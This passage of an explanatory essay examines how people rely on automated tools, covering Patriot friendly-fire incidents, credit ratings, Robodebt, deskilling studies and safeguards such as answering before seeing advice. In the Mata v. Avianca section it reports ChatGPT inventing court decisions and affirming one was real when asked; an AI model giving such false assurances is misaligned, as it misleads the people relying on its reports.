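During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, published a short summary of its classified report on the system. The Patriot software had misidentified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

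Two sources of information could have corrected the software. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that identifies them by radio, but this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Radar planes were also tracking them, but MIT Technology Review reported that the batteries had little or no contact with those planes. Unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, the Patriot operators couldn't check the software against another instrument in the next room.

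Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, and the batteries made two fatal mistakes, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so of the 11 targets in the summary that they fired at, two (18%) were friendly. When flights outnumber missiles by more than 4,000 to one, software that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of its missile warnings. An operator who knew only the one-in-20,000 figure could easily trust a warning too much.

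The Defense Science Board wrote that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software", but this doesn't show whether they trusted it too much when they fired. The board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It said the largely automatic procedure was suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

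Later accounts emphasise automation more. SpaceNews summarised the finding as the Patriot having too much autonomy, and *Patriot Wars* (2017), from the think tank CNAS, uses the shootings to introduce lessons about people working with automated weapons. Yet a person approved at least one of the shots, the one that killed the Navy pilot, according to the AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Over-trust is a plausible reason for that approval. But someone who believes a missile is approaching has very little time, and even a sceptical operator may have had no way to check.

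### Ratings that suited buyers and sellers

Before 2008, credit-rating agencies used statistical models to estimate the risk of securities that paid investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Investors used the ratings to decide what to buy. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

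The models gave too little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall across the whole country. To take an extreme, invented example, suppose a security loses money only if more than 20% of its 1,000 loans fail, and each loan has a 10% chance of failing. If the loans fail independently, about 100 will fail, and the chance of more than 200 failures is practically zero. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a national slump in which 40% of the loans fail, and otherwise about 6.7% fail. The average failure rate is still 10%, but the security now has a 10% chance of losing money.

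Some of the contrary evidence was easy to see, such as the steep rise in house prices and lenders' relaxed standards. According to the Commission, Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) before it developed a model for their particular risks in late 2006. The companies that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency.

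The Commission wrote that investors relied on the ratings, "often blindly", which supports the view that they trusted them too much. It added that some investors had to use the ratings, and that the amount of capital banks had to hold depended on them. A bank that doubted a rating but wanted to hold less capital would therefore have bought the same security as a bank that believed it. The losses helped cause a worldwide financial crisis, but they don't show how many buyers the ratings had deceived.

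### Debts calculated from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services used tax-office records of people's pay to look for benefit recipients who had earned more than they reported. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, but the scheme divided their yearly pay evenly across the year.

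Income averaging works only if someone earns about the same amount all year. The expert who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students' earnings were especially likely to vary during the tax year, because the academic year starts at a different time.

Suppose a student receives benefits for 13 fortnights and earns nothing, then leaves benefits and earns $1,500 in each of the next 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives $750 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the calculation shows an overpayment of $300 in each of the first 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total, although she owes nothing.

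Officials had warnings about Robodebt from the start. Another department, Social Services, said in January and February 2015 that the law might need to change, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, and the Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme continued (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). By the end of 2016 the scheme also faced heavy public criticism (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), but it lasted almost three more years.

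The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Over-trust is a poor explanation for this case. The Commissioner called income averaging "patently unreliable" in the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The scheme began as a budget measure to recover money, so officials who ignored years of objections had reasons to accept the results whether or not they were accurate.

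Often there was also no user who could have trusted the tool too much. The Commission named "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Its report described the automation as business rules that could not depart from defined actions (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Recipients had to do the checking, and they might need payslips from years earlier because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

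### Court cases that did not exist

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The chatbot gave him names and references for court decisions that supported the claim, but at least six of the decisions did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what happened next.

Schwartz asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. The airline's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz and a colleague submitted text that the chatbot had generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

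Schwartz testified that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent cases. His testimony is direct evidence that he trusted the tool too much at first, although he had an obvious interest in giving that explanation. The explanation doesn't account for what he did after the airline's lawyers warned him. The judge found bad faith, largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases instead of admitting the mistake. By then, it was also more convenient for them to believe the cases were real.

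Similar filings have continued. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about them, which listed several hundred by the end of 2025. Some involve lawyers and others involve people who represented themselves. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually check a citation in a few minutes, so lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot operators.

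### Faulty models and misused ones

The tool was wrong in all five cases, but the reasons that nobody corrected it were different.

| | Over-trust by users | Other reasons the error got through |
|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | Strong evidence | Silent failure, poor training |
| Patriot | Plausible | Little time, no link to other radar |
| Credit ratings | Strong for some buyers | Fees, capital rules |
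| Robodebt | Weak evidence | No human check, expected savings |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Strong at first | Reluctance to admit a mistake |

Banking regulators' term "model risk" covers all these reasons. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines it as the danger of adverse consequences from decisions based on model results that are "incorrect or misused". A model may contain errors, or people may misuse a sound one, for example by applying it outside the environment it was designed for. The rating models failed mostly because of errors, while the Patriot's failure was partly misuse, because the system did well against missiles but had procedures unsuited to crowded skies.

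The regulators also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and may think a model is safe simply because its results look favourable. Both warnings fit the buyers of highly rated securities, and also a government that expected to recover money.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", including those from decisions based on a model's output. They kept the point that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if people misuse it, but left the warning about favourable results out of the new passages on how banks develop and use models.

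The new definition also covers fewer tools. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank that calculated debts by Robodebt's method might not be using a "model". The regulators also left out generative AI, including chatbots, because they consider it too new and fast-changing. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC confirms that banks will not be criticised merely for departing from the guidance. It also says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Banks must still obey the law and avoid unsafe practices with any tool.

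### What would people have done without the tool?

Without GPS, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would probably have stayed clear of the shoal. They would have had to use Loran-C, which was accurate near the coast, and look harder for the buoys. They had all navigated without an integrated bridge system before, because this was the first ship with one that any of them had served on. On that voyage, the tool very likely left them worse off than their own judgement would have.

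The answer for the Patriot is different. Without the batteries, the three crew members would have survived, but nine Iraqi missiles would have continued towards areas the batteries were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

A fairer comparison is with the same batteries under closer human control. Operators with more time might have recognised the two aircraft, but they might also have reacted too slowly to a missile. People also make this kind of mistake without the software. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

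Many investors could not have judged thousands of loans themselves. Some would have bought the securities even without ratings, but the Commission concluded that sellers could not have marketed them without the agencies' approval. Without ratings, investors would therefore probably have bought fewer and lost less, though banks might have found other ways to finance risky loans.

Before Robodebt, department staff investigated income mismatches by hand and could ask employers for payroll records. Had they kept doing so, they would have found fewer real overpayments, because each case took longer, but sent far fewer false demands. Without the tool, Schwartz would have had to search a legal database or write a brief with less support. His client would probably have lost either way, because the judge dismissed the claim as too late. The invented cases mainly wasted the time of the court and the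 other side, and damaged the lawyers' reputations.

### Why disasters can't show how often tools do harm

In most of these cases, people would probably have done better without the tool. But the cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how people do with such tools in general. Inquiries don't look at the times when people used the tool and nothing went wrong, and they have no comparison group of people who worked without it.

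Suppose that ships with a navigation system make 10,000 voyages and run aground 12 times, and investigators conclude that in nine of those cases the crew trusted the system too much. Without the system, the same ships might have run aground 30 times on those voyages, in which case it prevented 60% of groundings, or only eight times, in which case it increased groundings by half. The investigators' findings about the 12 groundings would be the same either way, so they can't show whether the system made the ships safer.

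In a study cited by the NTSB, people's inadequate knowledge of their equipment was one of the causes of 35 out of 100 marine accidents. The most common problem was that they misused radar or didn't use it. The study didn't separate misuse from failure to use, but even if it had, it couldn't have shown whether radar makes ships safer, because it included only voyages that ended in accidents. The growing list of invented citations is also hard to interpret. It could be growing because lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them use chatbots, or because judges and opponents have learned to check.

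The Patriot inquiry is more informative than most because it assessed the whole campaign rather than only the accidents, so it reported the number of flights and the missiles the batteries stopped. But it had no comparison with batteries that left more decisions to their operators.

Inquiries are better at showing how a tool and its users fail together. Few researchers would have thought to test an alarm that compares two readings with the same error, but engineers who have read about the *Royal Majesty* can check their own systems for one.

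Hindsight also makes it hard to judge the people involved. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. A reader of the NTSB's findings sees the missing buoy, the strange lights and the white water one after another, already knowing what they meant, while the second officer encountered them over more than an hour. The NTSB didn't report how often lookouts had mentioned unexplained lights on safe voyages.

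Suppose that a ship is badly off course on one watch in 5,000. Each of three unexpected signs, such as a strange light, always appears when the ship is off course but also appears on one normal watch in 20. After one sign, the chance that the ship is off course is only about 0.4%. After all three, it is about 62%, if the signs are unrelated on normal watches. An officer who explains away each sign separately may be right that it probably means nothing on its own, but can miss that the three together mean the ship is probably off course.

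Even the first sign would have justified a check, because the officer only had to look at the Loran-C receiver. He had good reason to look without knowing about the danger to the ship that seems obvious in hindsight.

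## Does relying on a tool weaken the user's own judgement?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had all learned to navigate on ships without an integrated bridge system. An officer who had never worked without one might have had more trouble using Loran-C or finding the buoys. The comparisons so far have treated unaided performance as fixed, but it can decline if people stop practising, and it may never get very good if they learn the job with a tool.

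### How a tool can look better as its user gets worse

Suppose an insurance assessor judges 85% of claims correctly on her own. She gets a tool that is right 90% of the time. She never rejects its right answers, and she catches and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. After several years of relying on it, she has lost some of her skill.

| | At first | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor alone | 85% | 75% |
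| Tool alone | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the tool's errors she corrects | 60% | 20% |
| Assessor with the tool | 96% | 92% |
| Gain over her current unaided accuracy | 11 points | 17 points |
| Gain over her original unaided accuracy | 11 points | 7 points |

If her employer tests the tool again by having her judge some claims without it, its benefit will seem to have grown from 11 points to 17. But compared with her accuracy before she had the tool, the benefit has shrunk to 7 points. When the tool fails, she is 10 points less accurate than if she had never used it.

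Random assignment doesn't solve this problem if the people in the control group normally use the tool. Researchers need either a record of how well people did before they had the tool or a comparison group that never had it.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the danger in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. She explained that an experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner. The expert may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged adjustment.

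Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall things they seldom use. Operators learn how an industrial plant behaves mainly by acting and seeing the results, which they can't do if they only watch. Yet they usually have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A plant might therefore seem safe for years because of what its staff had learned before automation. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

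Her argument also applies to advice, since an operator who follows a computer's instructions gets no practice in working out what to do. But she didn't measure how quickly skills fade, and someone who reads a recommendation and then makes the decision may keep more skill than someone who only watches a machine.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

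Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after.

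| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, detection without it fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with AI was about three points higher than that, but still about three points lower than the doctors had achieved before AI arrived. Each three-point difference could be due to chance, but they show how a tool can look useful when it is compared only with a baseline that has fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has happened in randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, where the doctors examining the control group may have grown used to working with AI.

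The study was observational, however, and the introduction of AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers counted 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

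Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The centre with the highest starting rate had the largest fall, from 39.7% to 27.6%, as you would expect if that starting rate had been partly luck. At the other three combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to the marks on the screen and searched less thoroughly without them. A doctor could probably correct that habit faster than she could relearn a skill. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous. However, the study included only about 90 advanced adenomas.

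### Other evidence from colonoscopy

A longer study in Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had high detection rates before the hospital introduced AI kept improving even in examinations without it, and those with low rates showed no significant change.

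*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called these results reassuring but noted that they came from a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. The editorial also says that the fall in Poland was concentrated among less experienced doctors. That is hard to reconcile with the Polish study, in which every doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

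*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, disputes the reassuring interpretation. In the Japanese study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could hold steady while her examinations became less useful. But the study was observational, so the difference may have arisen because more of the patients with cancer were examined in the rooms without AI. The objection also concerns how well doctors work with the tool, rather than what they can still do without it.

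*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected American veterans' facilities that had AI devices with 97 control facilities, as Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. A loss of skill caused by the devices can't have inflated the net gain of about five points, because the study measured it against doctors at other facilities and rates from before the devices arrived. The study doesn't show how the doctors would do if they lost the devices. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it.

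### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

The effects of losing access to a tool are easier to study in schools, because pupils regularly sit exams without one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

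The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in different ways. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a version with safeguards, for which teachers had supplied the solutions and common mistakes, and which had instructions to give hints instead of answers. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results. (The figures for the two chatbots are estimates that adjust for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.)

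| | Practice score | Exam score without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. With the safeguards, pupils gained 36 points in practice and did about as well as the textbook group in the exam. The safeguards therefore seem to have prevented the harm, but the gain in practice produced no measurable gain in learning. The chatbot with safeguards differed from the ordinary one both in having the right solutions and in withholding them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

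Pupils seem to have copied the ordinary chatbot's answers without learning much from them, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where it often made errors of reasoning, pupils' practice scores fell sharply, but their scores on the matching exam problems were not clearly lower, which suggests that they had not simply learned the wrong methods from it.

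Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those whose chatbot had safeguards overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Like the planners who overrated what-if analysis, the pupils couldn't judge the tool's value from how helpful it felt.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

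The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one to seven points out of 27. Programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to it.

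The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check what an AI has written. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the group without AI how the library worked.

The programmers' scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. Four who had it write all their code finished fastest, in under 20 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been more skilled or more interested.

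The participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job, because the researchers paid them a fixed fee and told them to work as fast as they could. The experiment also lasted only about an hour. A programmer who used Trio every week might eventually catch up, or might never need to learn it.

### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

In the two experiments, the pupils and the programmers failed to learn something new. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Of these studies, only the Polish one found such a loss, and it can't establish the cause.

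Other evidence on learning is mixed. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, but notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show that AI harmed learning.

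AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to practise mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024) reports that Harvard students also seemed to learn more physics with an AI tutor that followed their instructors' directions for each lesson. Designers built both tools to teach, whereas most decision aids exist to get a decision made.

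### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill does little harm if the tool is always available and does the job better than the user ever could. Few people are worse off because they can't work out a square root by hand. The assessor in the earlier example is also better off with her tool, even after her skill has faded. If f is the share of claims she has to judge without it, her average accuracy falls to the original 85% when

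92 × (1 − f) + 75 × f = 85,

which means that f is about 41%. Few tools fail that often. But if mistakes made without the tool cost ten times as much as other mistakes, she becomes worse off once f passes about 6.5%. Bainbridge's operators were in this position, because they had to take over in emergencies.

Losing a skill matters more if the user has to catch the tool's errors. Suppose new kinds of claim reduce the tool's accuracy from 90% to 70%, but the assessor judges them as well as any others. With her original skill, she would correct 60% of the tool's errors and be right in 88% of cases, which is still better than the 85% she used to achieve alone. With her faded skill, she corrects only 20% and is right in 76%. She is now nine percentage points less accurate than before she had the tool, even though she has always had access to it since. If her employer tested her without it now,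 she would be right in 75% of cases, so the tool would still seem to help.

Such a loss is even harder to detect among people who trained with the tool, because there is no record of how well they did before they had it. Their employer could compare them with colleagues who trained without it, but those colleagues will eventually retire.

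## Which safeguards keep an aided decision from being worse?

The insurance assessor's skill declined because she relied on the tool instead of judging claims herself. Her employer could prevent this by having her judge each claim before anyone compares her answer with the tool's. Other safeguards let her see the advice but change how it appears, how she trains or when she may reject it.

### Separate answers and a second person

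*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way of keeping answers independent. A person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of all three, but the second person is needed only to break a tie.

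Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure is then right in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

of cases. The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. The second person has to decide 38% of the cases.

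In practice, people's errors overlap, so Berger and colleagues used ten datasets from earlier studies, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had worked without AI and calculated what the procedure would have decided from their answers. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled difference of 4.45 points.

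The second person agreed with the AI's right answers far more often than people receiving advice did, which helps explain this result. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice.

| Cases in every 100 where the first person and the AI disagree | Right with ordinary advice | Right with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21 cases) | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
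| AI is wrong (13 cases) | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total (34 cases) | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. They avoided many of its errors this way but missed out on more of its correct answers, because the AI was right 77% of the time overall. The second person solved the case without an earlier answer to defend. She did worse when the AI was wrong because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

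The procedure also did better on average than people working alone. It was about 16 points more accurate when the AI was right and 17 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, it would help whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. But it does more harm than ordinary advice when the AI is wrong. If mistakes in those cases are more than about three times as serious as other mistakes, ordinary advice is the better choice.

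The main drawback is the extra labour, since the second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with one person receiving advice, so part of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the answers separate. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with ordinary advice when the second person came from the most accurate third, but one to three points lower when they came from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore ask trainees to answer first and call on senior doctors only for disagreements.

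The procedure can fail if people are poor at the task. When Berger and colleagues compared it with advice that came with explanations, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three concerned fake hotel reviews, which people working alone judged correctly only 51% of the time. Peng and colleagues' theorem also rules out a fixed voting rule that is safe in every setting. Because the results come from recombined answers, they don't show how people would behave if they knew they were settling a disagreement.

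### Answering first or waiting

A cheaper option is to make the same person think before seeing the advice. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, and some of these also saw its confidence when it was unsure. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Another group had no AI.

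| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.) When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy more than tripled if they were forced to think. Without an unaided group for comparison, this might have looked like a success, but people working alone did far better on the same meals. Results from those meals alone would make the AI's advice look harmful overall, when both ways of showing it raised accuracy across all the meals by about 14 points.

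None of the three forcing designs was clearly best. People found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. In general, the better people did when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the less they trusted the AI and wanted to use it. A company that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred might therefore pick the one that protects them least.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Participants had to identify the ingredient and choose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy demanding thought got both parts right in 2% of cases without forcing and 11% with it. The others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the easier part, identifying the ingredient, both groups gained about equally.

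Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations made no significant difference in the pooled experiments on AI assistance, perhaps because many explanations are hard to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving one. Similarly, a program's reading of a contract is easier to check if the program quotes the clause it relied on, whereas a list of the factors that influenced a risk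 score may leave the user with as much work as before.

Confidence scores help only if they are lower when the tool is wrong. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee this. A tool that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that included three sets about deception. On those sets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Displaying that confidence would have given users a number to rely on without helping them find the errors.

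### Tools that sometimes give no advice

A tool that can estimate its confidence in each answer could withhold those with the lowest confidence, a practice researchers call abstention. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and half of those errors are among its 100 lowest-confidence answers. Withholding those 100 lowers the error rate of the answers it gives from 10% to 5.6%. But users are better off only if they do better alone on the 100 withheld cases than they would have with advice that is right half the time. They might also check the other 900 answers less carefully, because they assume that the tool gives only high-confidence answers.

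In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight decisions about personal finance. Each person chose an option, received advice from an AI and could then change the choice. The AI gave some participants no advice on two of the middle four decisions, while the others always received advice. The researchers measured how often people accepted the AI's recommendations on the last two decisions.

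| Accepted the AI's recommendation | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes gave none |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38% | 53% |
| The other 340 | 73% | 68% |

The fall among the other 340 could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline rather than made the AI more persuasive. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted 57% of it before the groups' middle decisions began to differ and 41% afterwards. Experts in the abstention group accepted 61% before and 67% afterwards.

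Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that frequent advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort with abstention, but in the researchers' model this accounted for only about two points of extra acceptance. People's responses depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy before advice didn't predict how they responded.

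However, the experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from errors, because the AI's advice was always right and the researchers withheld it at random. Participants believed the AI gave advice when its input would be useful. The results therefore concern under-reliance, and suggest that giving less advice may keep the attention of confident users who would otherwise start to ignore the tool.

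### Two possible answers, or smaller questions

When a tool's answer is uncertain, it can show its two most likely answers and make the user choose, instead of withholding an answer. Xu and colleagues tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants with no special expertise got 28.4% of these questions right on their own and 38.3% after seeing two answers with short explanations. The model alone got 37.7% right.

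Most of the gain came from questions that the model got right on its own, where people improved by 17 points. On the questions it got wrong, they improved by 5 points, which could be due to chance. Showing two answers didn't noticeably harm people when the model was wrong, but those questions were hard, and people would have got few of them right anyway. People also tended to settle on the first answer and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

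Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones. The model answered most of them, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It made no difference on deception tasks and lowered accuracy by 42 points on a set of hard science questions. In the deception tasks, the model often wrote questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether one of the speakers was behaving suspiciously. Like people who saw a shortened fault tree, participants could work carefully through every part and still miss what the tool had left out.

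The gains from smaller questions, unlike those from two answers, weren't concentrated where the model was right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, but they write in their description of the method that people did see them, so the explanation is uncertain. Neither design helped much overall. When the researchers used people's answers only where the model seemed unsure, accuracy across all the questions was at most 0.4 points higher than the model's own, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

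### Practice with a tool that fails

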